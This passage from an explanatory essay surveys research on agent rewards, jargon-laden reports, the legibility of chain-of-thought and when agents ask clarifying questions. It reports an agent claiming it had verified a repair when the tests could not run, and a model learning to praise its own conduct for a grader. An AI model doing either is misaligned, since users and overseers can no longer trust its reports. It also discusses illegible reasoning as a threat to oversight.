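- **Preferences.** The agent gained 0.05 for respecting the user's preference and lost a varying amount for each violation.

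The training formula capped each rollout's total reward at 1, so a rollout with full marks for the task could benefit from the bonuses only if they offset a penalty. Each group contained eight rollouts, and training ran for 200 steps. Sun and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the communication rewards. All the requests were vague. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Version | Coding: task | Coding: asking | Coding: preferences | Research: task | Research: asking | Research: preferences |
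|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| Task and asking | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| All three rewards | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |

With the task reward alone, the agent became much better at both coding and research but worse at respecting preferences, by about 12 points in coding and 17 in research. The researchers also describe a decline in asking, but the final scores for asking fell only 1.25 points in coding and rose 2 points in research, so the damage was mostly to how the agent asked.

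Without a reward for following preferences, the agent could become much worse at following particular ones. Before training, it always obeyed a request to put its questions in JSON, a simple data format. By the end of training without that reward, it did so only 30% of the time. Scores for some preferences rose at first and began to fall after about 100 steps, so a shorter experiment might have missed the decline.

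The agent trained on all three rewards improved on every measure compared with the starting model. Better task completion therefore does not have to come with worse communication, at least for the kind of communication this experiment measured.

Its advantage in task completion over the task-only version is much less certain. It scored 1.18 points higher in research, or roughly one question in 100, and 0.51 points lower in coding. The table gives one figure per version and no spread across repeated training runs, so differences this small could be chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents without the asking reward waste questions on things the user can't easily answer. That would fit the low task scores of the version with only the task and preference rewards, but it doesn't explain why the task-only version did best in coding. The safer conclusion is that the agent learned to ask far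 better questions with little or no loss in these task scores.

Asking questions mattered because the vague requests left out so much. When agents could not ask any, they scored 64.50 in coding on the precise requests and 44.11 on the vague ones. Good questions might recover that difference of about 20 points, so even a reward based only on the finished task gives agents some incentive to keep asking them.

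Rewarding only the finished task may also leave an agent asking too many questions. In preliminary trials without the bonus and the penalties for asking, the agent asked the user an average of 4.65 questions, and only about half were good. With the penalties it asked 0.81, of which about 90% were good. With the bonus as well it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. An agent rewarded only for finishing the task is therefore likely to ask too much when a simulated user answers without penalty, and to stay silent when nobody answers.

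The researchers also gave the coding agent a harder job that it hadn't trained on: repairing the faults and passing the tests. With vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. With the original, precise requests, it fell from 55.8% to about 53%. The communication rewards may have caused this drop, but it could also come from training on a narrower task, and there is no version trained only on task rewards to compare it with.

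The largest gap is that no part of the reward scored the final report. The preferences concerned the agent's questions, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent that learns to ask well would also explain "R2". Comments from people who tried the agent give some reason for doubt. They found that it often asked useful questions and explained its reasoning clearly, but sometimes said it had verified a repair when the tests could not run.

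### Nearby results from 2026

Later studies ran similar but not identical experiments, and Zhao, Wen and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to serve simulated airline and shop customers. One version of each model learned only from whether the task succeeded, while the other also learned from how the customer reacted. If the customer confirmed something or supplied information the agent had asked for, the agent earned credit for the stretch of work just before that reply. If the customer asked for clarification, challenged a solution or changed their mind, the agent lost credit for that stretch.

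Both versions used the same simulated customers, starting model and training data, and the researchers trained each version three times. Across nine sets of test tasks, the added credit raised average success by 5.91 points for the smaller model and 10.22 for the larger one. The version with the added credit scored higher in every run. In a single run with the smaller model, randomising whether reactions counted as good or bad removed the gain, so the gain depended on the meaning of the reactions.

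The results behind the averages were very uneven. On the two of the nine sets that concerned telephone and internet faults, the larger model's scores rose from 26.3 to 83.6 and from 50.6 to 82.7. Its average over the other seven rose by less than half a point. In the telecom tasks, customers have to carry out some of the steps on their own devices, so it makes sense that learning from their reactions helps most there. An overnight repair is very different because the agent can finish it without the engineer.

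This study supports the idea that a reward connected to communication can improve task completion. It does not measure whether communication improved, because the main scores record only whether the task ended correctly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports gains in both task completion and communication after training on engineers' feedback, but it compared this training with ordinary fine-tuning, not with a task-only reward. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model that learned to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks and matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

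Extra rewards can also do harm. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found that poorly designed rewards for individual turns in a customer-service conversation cut task performance by up to 14 percentage points. To set rewards that worked, they first had to examine which behaviour separated good rollouts from bad ones. So although one experiment found no trade-off, developers can't assume the same will hold for any plausible communication reward.

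### How far this explains commercial agents

These experiments make Ronacher's suspicion about the rewards behind GPT-6 Astra reasonable, but OpenAI has not published the rewards that would confirm it.

The Qwen team writes in *The Verification Horizon* that the vast majority of agent training relies on test suites to check whether a task is complete. This is a developer's description of its field, not a survey. The training it describes may also use other rewards or be followed by a separate round of preference training.

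In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 resembled a model trained only on tasks when it was coding, but less so when it was doing research. In coding it scored 55.83 for the task, about as well as the versions trained for it, but only 36.60 for asking and 12.96 for respecting preferences. In research its preference score was 71.36, far above the task-only version's 48.21. Training that neglected communication in general would not obviously explain this difference. GPT-5 was also new to this environment, while the other models had practised in it.

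Cursor has published a rare description of the rewards used to train a commercial agent, and they cover more than completing the task. Its team rewards coding style and communication, and penalises faults such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. It also penalises length, including the length of the final message. The report doesn't give the size of the communication reward, so outsiders can't tell whether that reward or the length penalty has more influence on the final message.

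Cursor also watches for unwanted habits during training and adds rewards that discourage them when necessary. At one point its model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. These habits resemble the dense scripts that Ronacher disliked in Astra. This is modest support for his explanation, because it shows that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can produce such habits in a commercial model, but it also shows that a company can notice them and train against them.

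## How shorthand from long work reaches the user

The agent in the payment example had no shorthand of its own when it started in the evening, but by morning it was using "path B" and "T3" in writing to someone who had never seen those terms.

### From a working label to the final report

A language model picks each word based on the text in its prompt, and an agent's prompt contains most of what the agent has already written. The agent probably explained "path B" when it first used the label, for example as "path B, where the repeated charge gets a new reference number". The next time, it could leave the explanation out because it was only a few lines up. A hundred steps later, the prompt contains the bare label dozens of times, so the agent is most likely to use it when referring to that part of the code. If the harness then compacts the history, the summary may include "path B" without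 the sentence that explained it.

When the work is done, the same model writes the final report from the same prompt. The prompt marks which messages went to the engineer, so the model could infer that she doesn't know the label, but nothing makes it do so.

This account is an inference from how agents run, and none of the studies below follows a label through a commercial agent's overnight run. But users have described parts of the process. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a guide built on complaints from Reddit, quotes a programmer whose application uses the term "initialVerification". Claude started writing "IV" everywhere, and the programmer eventually added automatic rules to reject it.

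People shorten their descriptions too. In 1986 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of students arrange abstract tangram figures. One partner knew the right order and described each figure to the other. They did this six times with the same figures. The describer used about 40 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the last. One describer first called a figure a person ice skating with both arms stretched out, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

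Three years later, Michael Schober and Clark added overhearers, who tried to arrange the figures from the same conversation but could not speak to the pair. Overhearers who heard every word still placed fewer figures correctly than the partner did, and those who began listening partway through did even worse. The engineer is worse off than any of them because she gets only the last round.

This is only an analogy. In the experiments, a partner accepted "the ice skater" before it became a label and agreed to each step of the shortening, whereas nobody was there to object to "path B". The causes may also differ, since repetition in the prompt could be enough to shorten a model's descriptions without anything like a shared understanding. People also usually notice when a stranger joins them and go back to the long version, but the overnight report still uses the shorthand.

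### What users call Claudish

Users call the compressed English of Claude and some other coding agents "Claudish". The name's origin isn't established, though one guess credits Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a Claudish translator, says only that "people" came up with the name.

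Deng describes a style that uses compact technical terms to state fairly complicated relationships in very few words. Something that depends on a condition is "gated on" it, and a part that other parts rely on is "load-bearing". He found that many of these words were existing technical terms that he hadn't known. Claude can combine precise terms from more fields than any one person is likely to know, so a sentence can be accurate even though most readers can't follow it. Deng also says that the style becomes easy to read with practice, and he has caught himself using it, for example by calling things "byte-identical".

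Linguists have started to measure this style. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for grammatical features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. (This is a different Clark.) Their examples give a good idea of what users complain about:

- **Stacked nouns.** An OpenAI model reported that it had fixed "absolute dotfile backup path handling". The reader has to work out which noun belongs to which.
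- **Things as actors.** One reply has "is_file() swallows that and returns False", where a plainer writer might say that the function hides the problem by answering "no".
- **Nouns as verbs.** Claude Fable 5 told someone to "calendar it".
- **Rare word pairs.** In one coding session Claude Opus 5 repeatedly described tests as "verified red", which presumably means that it had confirmed they failed on the old code.

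Most of these save words. "This asymmetry bites", for example, is shorter than an explanation of what goes wrong and for whom. Any one of them is harmless, and good human writers use them all, but they become tiring when every sentence has two or three.

The worst fault is missing context, which can make even a grammatically simple message unclear. "R2 blocked on you" has no stacked nouns or strange verbs, but it is unclear to a reader who doesn't know what "R2" refers to. Users describe the same problem when Claude revises a document and the new version is full of headings like "Retracted", written for someone who remembers the first. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning text, which can be coherent line by line but skip a step that only a stronger model can fill in.

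Clark and colleagues collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from up to 14 models. In the coding sessions, nine leading or nearly leading models looked for and repaired bugs in real software projects. A simulated owner asked questions and saw only the models' messages, not their commands or code changes. The researchers analysed only the last message of each turn, not what the models wrote between tool calls, so their results concern the text that reaches a user.

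They compared this text with similar human writing, such as film subtitles for the conversations and posts on the question site StackExchange for the coding. They also machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed roughly the same content without it.

All nine models used human-like verbs with lifeless subjects, and rare word combinations, more often than people do. Most also stacked more nouns. After the round trip, rare word combinations, nouns used as verbs and human-like verbs with lifeless subjects generally became less common. The changes were smaller for essays, which the models wrote from a single prompt, than for chat and coding. The researchers suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression. That fits the overnight report, but essays also differ from chats in subject and audience, so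 the length of the exchange may not be the reason.

The researchers counted features that make reading harder on average, but did not ask people what the replies meant. Their counts still agree with some of what users say. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and Mowshowitz preferred Opus 5.5 for editing.

### What training does to reasoning text

An agent coins most of its labels in its reasoning text, so it matters whether training makes that text harder to read. Legibility also matters for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of two things people need to oversee a model by reading its reasoning.

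DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the best-known early case. It trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) traces the mixing to the underlying model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers whether or not it kept to one language.

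To address this, the company first trained its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, readable style. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it added a reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Later rounds of training used more examples and rewarded helpfulness.

The language reward lowered performance, though DeepSeek called the drop slight. This is one of the few cases where a developer has measured how making reasoning more readable affects performance and found a loss. R1 was still easier to read than R1-Zero and scored well above it on AIME 2024, at 79.8%. But R1 had also had much more training, so the comparison with and without the language reward is better evidence of the trade-off. The reward also covered only one part of legibility, which was whether the model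 kept to one language. Shorthand such as "RC: gw timeout → retry → new ikey" would probably score quite well because it doesn't mix languages.

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, describes writing closer to the labels in the payment example. It reports that Mythos 5's reasoning text is "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. The difficult passages are usually "dense, jargon-filled, or telegraphic writing", and in rare cases they are "almost completely illegible".

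The worst cases appear in transcripts from training. Anthropic used earlier Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand of these transcripts, and researchers read many of the summaries and the related transcripts. In a few environments with long rollouts, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. In the most extreme case, a card puzzle, the model near the end of training would start a game in ordinary language, but in most of the long attempts its language gradually became incomprehensible. The published sample strings together card symbols, arrows and labels such as "t8-dig", which seems to mean digging through the eighth column of cards. It also contains skull emojis, a German curse and a long scream in capital letters.

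Illegible thinking also appeared outside training. Anthropic ran about 2,900 test sessions per model and had another Claude model score them. Illegible thinking was clearly more common in Mythos 5 than in the three earlier models it was compared with. In one session, Mythos 5 put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence.

At the end of such a passage, shortly before the model calls a tool or answers a person, it "typically switches back to a more normal register". But what it writes then could still contain the labels. People who tried the model before its release complained of "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places", and said it offered fewer explanations of what it was doing. Anthropic doesn't say how often the switch fails, or whether the complaints came from long jobs.

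Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the safety findings. The review gives a small hint about the cause. It lists reasoning legibility among the ways Mythos 5 had got worse, and adds that staff had expected some of these regressions as a result of decisions made to improve the model in other ways. It doesn't specify which ones, so legibility may not have been among them.

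#### A study that did not hold up well

The 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to show that the problem was widespread. Its author gave several models difficult science questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how illegible their reasoning was. R1 averaged about 4.3, with higher ratings meaning less legible reasoning.

People can download R1 and run it themselves, but researchers often pay an outside company to run it for them. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that the company used in the original study had set the model up badly, so he repeated the R1 experiment with the same code and a different company. He again used 100 questions from a set called GPQA Diamond, and the model attempted each one three times.

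| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Rated 5 or higher | Rated 7 or higher | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 4.31 | 34.9% | 20.3% | 40.3% |
| Repeat | 2.28 | 0.5% | 0% | 28.8% |

The gibberish disappeared, and R1 made fewer mistakes. On the questions where the original reasoning had been worst, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. A faulty installation explains both changes better than the idea that the strange text was an efficient private language, because R1 should have done worse without such a language.

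The 2025 paper's author replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. The author also thought the judge had sometimes given bad ratings to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Some other results may still hold, including signs that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. The results for Qwen models may depend less on who ran them.

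The use of language models to judge legibility is a more general weakness of this research. *CLORE* (2026) averages the ratings of three commercial models to reduce the bias of any one. But it asks them what percentage of a text is "illegible or task-irrelevant", so a clear digression counts the same as gibberish. The three models may also all rate a passage as easy to read when a person couldn't follow it.

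#### Drift or a bad start

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, is the strangest example. Its reasoning contained strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and nobody has blamed this language on an outside company. Researchers argue about what such strings mean in the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a post on the LessWrong forum.

Some think that words in the reasoning drift from their usual meanings unless the developer intervenes, because training that rewards only the result does nothing to prevent it. R1-Zero supports this view. Others think that a model which starts reinforcement learning with readable reasoning will mostly keep it, and that o3 had a bad starting point. They note that models from many other developers, some more capable than o3, reason in nearly ordinary English. The first group answers that those developers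 may have trained the reasoning to be readable, and that outsiders can't tell whether they did.

According to one commenter who had studied o3's reasoning, the repetition of filler words seems to have come from safety training that OpenAI applied later. Before that training, the reasoning looked less broken, but some words had already taken on new meanings. Those altered meanings resemble "path B" much more than "disclaim disclaim" does.

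Newer models aren't always more legible either. Another commenter quotes tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, in which 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These words often made sense in context, but an English reader would still have had to look them up.

### Why a model might write this way to people

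Strange reasoning text doesn't necessarily produce strange reports, and several other causes could produce Claudish without it. We would expect different results from each cause.

| Proposed cause | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text leaks into reports | The denser a model's reasoning on a job, the denser its report; plainer reasoning leads to plainer reports |
| Length penalties | Models trained with a stronger penalty drop more words, even from sentences unlike those in training |
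| Coding-heavy training data | Technical vocabulary appears in the very first reply, before any work, and on subjects unrelated to code |
| Training text written by other models | A model picks up the habits of the model that wrote its training text |
| Model graders | Graders give high marks to reports that human readers fail to understand |

Researchers have tested length penalties most directly. Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. They used GRPO, the method explained earlier, and varied the penalty per token. Most of the sentences had a longer and a shorter correct version, for example with and without an optional "that". People use both versions and tend to keep the "that" when the next words are harder to predict.

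When the researchers left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, even the smallest penalty for length made the model choose the short version almost every time in all three training runs. The model also dropped "that" from similar constructions it had not practised, but the habit spread to only one of the four unrelated constructions they tested. With the drift penalty, the preference for short versions grew more slowly.

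The researchers never asked the model to be terse, and it still did its task correctly, so the result is good evidence that a length penalty can change grammar. It is much weaker evidence about invented labels. Readers don't need to have seen any earlier work to understand a sentence that omits "that", and the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, writes single sentences and so has no long task in which to develop shorthand.

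With neither a length penalty nor a drift penalty, some runs ended up always choosing the short version and others never chose it, depending only on chance. That fits the *Echo Chamber* experiments, in which rewards for correct answers pushed models towards one format. A developer could therefore remove its length penalty and still get an odd style.

Length penalties are also hard to reconcile with Fable 5 sometimes writing too much. A developer might penalize long reasoning but not a long final report, in which case the shorthand would have to spread from the reasoning to the report.

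Shorthand may also leak from the model's reasoning into its reports. The same model writes both, and Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 warns about shorthand particularly after long work, when the reasoning has had the most time to drift. The pilot users' complaints also fit this explanation. The switch back to normal language is evidence against it, at least in its simplest form. A good test would have a model reason in plain words on half of a set of long jobs, then compare the reports from both halves. None of the studies above does this.

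Coding-heavy training data would account for the vocabulary that Deng describes, since terms like "gated on" come from technical work. It would also explain why the difficult features turn up in conversations about cats and guitars, where there has been no long job to abbreviate. Clark and colleagues tested three versions of Olmo 3, an open model: one that had only learned to predict text, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. Rare word pairs and similar features increased from each version to the next, and the reasoning version was about as extreme as the leading commercial models. So the first round of training, on ordinary text, can't be the whole explanation. But the later rounds changed both the examples and the rewards, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

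Language models wrote some of those later examples. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) observes that models trained even partly on Claude's output, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, sound like Claude, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 sound more normal. This is one reader's impression, and it concerns punchy short sentences more than compressed reports. Still, models could plausibly inherit a style this way. In the LessWrong discussion, one researcher guesses that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning, which would explain why some of o3's odd words reappear in them. Inheritance can explain how a style spreads and why it outlasts the conditions that produced it, but not how the style began.

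The last explanation is that developers use language models to grade reports, and those graders can interpret shorthand that people can't. Developers can give a grader the whole history of the job, which makes "R2" clear. Even without the history, the grader shares Deng's many technical vocabularies.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that graders shape how Claude presents its work. In some coding environments, part of the reward came from a model that judged Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers looked in an earlier version of Mythos 5 for internal activity associated with being graded. They found a lot of it in these environments and much less in ordinary use by staff. When they suppressed this activity, the model less often flagged small decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which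 suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. Anthropic calls the effects mainly superficial and says that the habits are "not even obviously desirable".

A model can therefore learn to write for its grader, but all three habits make a report longer, and none of them is shorthand. To test the explanation properly, researchers would show the same final reports to a model grader and to people who hadn't seen the work, and ask both what the agent had done. If the grader could explain "R2 blocked on you" and the people couldn't, training on the grader's scores would do nothing to remove the label.

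## When an agent should ask, report or carry on

An agent that writes plain reports can still waste the engineer's night by guessing wrong about what she wanted. Suppose that at eight in the evening it realizes her request to fix the payment fault could mean two things. She may want a small patch to the current code, or she may want the agent to finish moving payments to a new service that her team has half built. The agent thinks the patch is more likely. It can ask her and wait, or start on the patch.

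### The price of a question

Asking pays when a wrong guess would cost more, on average, than the question does:

$$p \times R > W + I$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the guess is wrong, and $R$ is the time needed to redo the work. $W$ is how long the work stops while the agent waits, and $I$ is the time the user loses to the interruption.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has misread the request, and redoing the work would take 120 minutes. Guessing then loses 36 minutes on average. If the engineer is still at her desk and would answer within 10 minutes, the agent should ask, unless the interruption itself would take up more than another 26 minutes of her time. If she has gone to bed and won't answer for 480 minutes, the agent should start on the patch and state its assumption where she will see it, because even a wrong guess would lose only 120 minutes.

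The figure of 480 minutes slightly overstates the loss, because she doesn't need the repair while she is asleep. If the agent stops with three hours of work left, she waits three hours after she gets up, compared with an average of 36 minutes if it guesses, so guessing is still better.

The agent can also send a progress update that names its assumption, and keep working. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineer sees the message and replies within 10 minutes. If she does, a wrong guess wastes only those 10 minutes, so the average loss is 3 minutes. If she doesn't, the average loss is still 36 minutes. The expected loss is therefore about 20 minutes instead of 36, and she is free to ignore the message. This works only if the harness can deliver a message without ending the agent's turn.

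This calculation doesn't work when the action can't be undone. If the agent refunds 212 customers and the engineer didn't want that, she can't recover the money by spending more time on it. The agent should finish everything else and hold the refunds until she wakes, however long that takes.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, lists three drawbacks of asking the user a question: the interruption, the delay and the loss of trust when an agent asks too often. The loss of trust is the hardest to measure in minutes. A user who has answered five pointless questions may skim the sixth, even if it is about something important, such as refunds.

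### Looking for the answer first

Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself, for example in an old ticket where the engineer's team wrote that it wants to keep the current payment code until spring. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that can search for the missing information, ask a person, or continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

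In the model, $p$ is the chance that the records contain the answer at all (not, as above, the chance of a wrong guess), and $\alpha$ is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If there is a 60% chance that the team wrote the answer down, and each search has a 50% chance of finding a written answer, the agent's first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that the next search succeeds drops to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the team never wrote the answer down. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

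In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because it can keep busy until the reply comes. If the engineer takes 10 minutes to reply and the agent has half an hour of work that doesn't depend on her answer, the wait doesn't delay it. An agent that asks only once it is stuck sits idle for the whole wait. An agent that asks early can also keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

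When one person oversees several agents, a question that is worth asking on its own may hold up a more urgent one from another agent. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking worked out for each agent separately is always best. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31% below those of three common rules for when to ask.

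The model assumes that the user's answers are always correct, that the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed, and that the agent knows when it lacks information. In experiments, real agents most often go wrong on the last of these.

### When an answer comes too late

To measure when an answer still helps, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 tasks that each lacked one piece of information. They gave the agent that information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps it normally needed for the full request. The agents couldn't ask, so the results don't depend on whether they had noticed the gap. In the tool-use tasks, where timing mattered most, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

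| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | In the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| An input, such as which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

An early answer about the goal helped almost as much as a complete request, but a late one didn't help. This makes sense because nearly every step depends on the goal, while only some depend on a particular file.

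The researchers conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. This overstates how long it stays useful, since the gain is only three points from 30% onwards. They also write that any clarification after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. Their code-repair results contradict this, because telling the agent about a missing rule or limit 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%.

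The tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. These tasks are too short for the percentages to apply directly to a night of several hundred commands. But the finding about goals suggests that the agent should settle whether to patch or move to the new service before it does much else.

Models didn't time their questions this way when they could ask at any point. Gulati and colleagues tested three models in a further 300 sessions with incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task was incomplete, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much, although the researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" and its questions about goals did come too late.

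### How agents handle incomplete requests

#### Software repairs

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, reports the most detailed experiment on coding. GPT-4o shortened each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified to a vague summary. Agents then worked with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who knew the full report and answered questions about it.

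In the last condition, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, which improved success by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while two weaker open models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54% of theirs. The gains may be larger than they would be in ordinary work, because GPT-4o removed more code and error messages than real users usually leave out, and the simulated user may be more cooperative than a busy person.

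The agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The researchers randomly gave them either a full report or a summary, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. In the table, a missed question is one the agent didn't ask when it had only the summary, and a needless question is one it asked when it had the full report.

| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
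|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, regardless of its instructions. Under the strong prompt, Llama asked almost every user a question. The same prompt made Sonnet 3.5 ask more often, so it missed fewer necessary questions but asked more needless ones. More encouragingly, the strong prompt reduced both errors in Sonnet 4, which shows that an agent can get better at telling when it needs to ask.

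The models also differed in what they asked. The two Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, typically how the program should behave. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and Deepseek asked about details of the code that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. In the payment example, whether to patch the present code or finish the new service is a better question than which function creates the reference number, which the agent can look up and the engineer may not remember.

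All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the table says little about which current model asks best.

#### Errands and phone tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models on everyday errands. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents order deliveries, book travel and run similar errands for 56 simulated users. Together, these users have more than 2,000 preferences, scattered through their old conversations and their purchase and search records.

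In some tasks, the right choice depended on a fact that the agent didn't have. For example, a user might want a table outside only if the children aren't coming. The agent had to notice that the fact was missing and ask for it or look it up. Claude models averaged 46.0 on the ordinary tasks and 27.4 on these, DeepSeek models 44.1 and 27.8, and GLM models 36.4 and 19.3. Chen and colleagues report that the agents often went ahead with incomplete information. That may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

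*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Ohio State University, separated these causes better. It gave agents 130 incomplete tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. It classified every missing detail as either something the agent could work out from the user's history, such as which restaurant is the usual one, or something only the user knew, such as the time and the number of guests.

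In the table, "actions done" is the share of required operations the agent carried out, regardless of which restaurant or time it chose. "Needed details asked for" is the share of details known only to the user that the agent requested. "Useful requests" is the share of the agent's requests that got a new one of these details from the user.

| Agent | Actions done | Whole task right | Needed details asked for | Useful requests |
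|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to ask first | 82.0% | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B, told to ask first | 76.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
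| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |

By default, all seven agents asked too little. Opus 5 did nearly everything required on the phone, but it asked for fewer than half the details that only the user could supply and got fewer than half the tasks entirely right. Where they could, the researchers chose answers that differed from the apps' pre-filled values, so an agent that accepts those values does worse on this test than it would in daily life.

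Telling Sonnet 5 to ask its questions before starting raised its success rate by almost 15 percentage points. It also sent an average of 1.37 messages with questions per task, up from 0.24, and most of its requests were now unnecessary. This is roughly eight extra messages for each extra task it got right. Most people would answer eight short messages to avoid a wrong flight but not a wrong pizza topping, so whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the task.

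Ning and colleagues also read failed attempts by two of the agents and found that they failed to ask in two ways. In a silent guess, the agent notices that something is missing but picks a value anyway. Qwen often considered in its reasoning text whether to ask, then decided against it. A silent default happens when the agent never notices that there is a choice. For example, one agent booked a round trip for the dates the app had already filled in.

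These faults need different remedies. An agent that guesses silently may only need a better sense of how much harm a wrong guess could do, but the rule at the start of this section can't help an agent that doesn't notice it is guessing. The agents noticed visible obstacles more easily, and they asked 2.3 times as many questions when a user's usual choice was unavailable. A missing date or a request for a "fix" that could mean two things causes no error message.

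### Pauses and interruptions in real use

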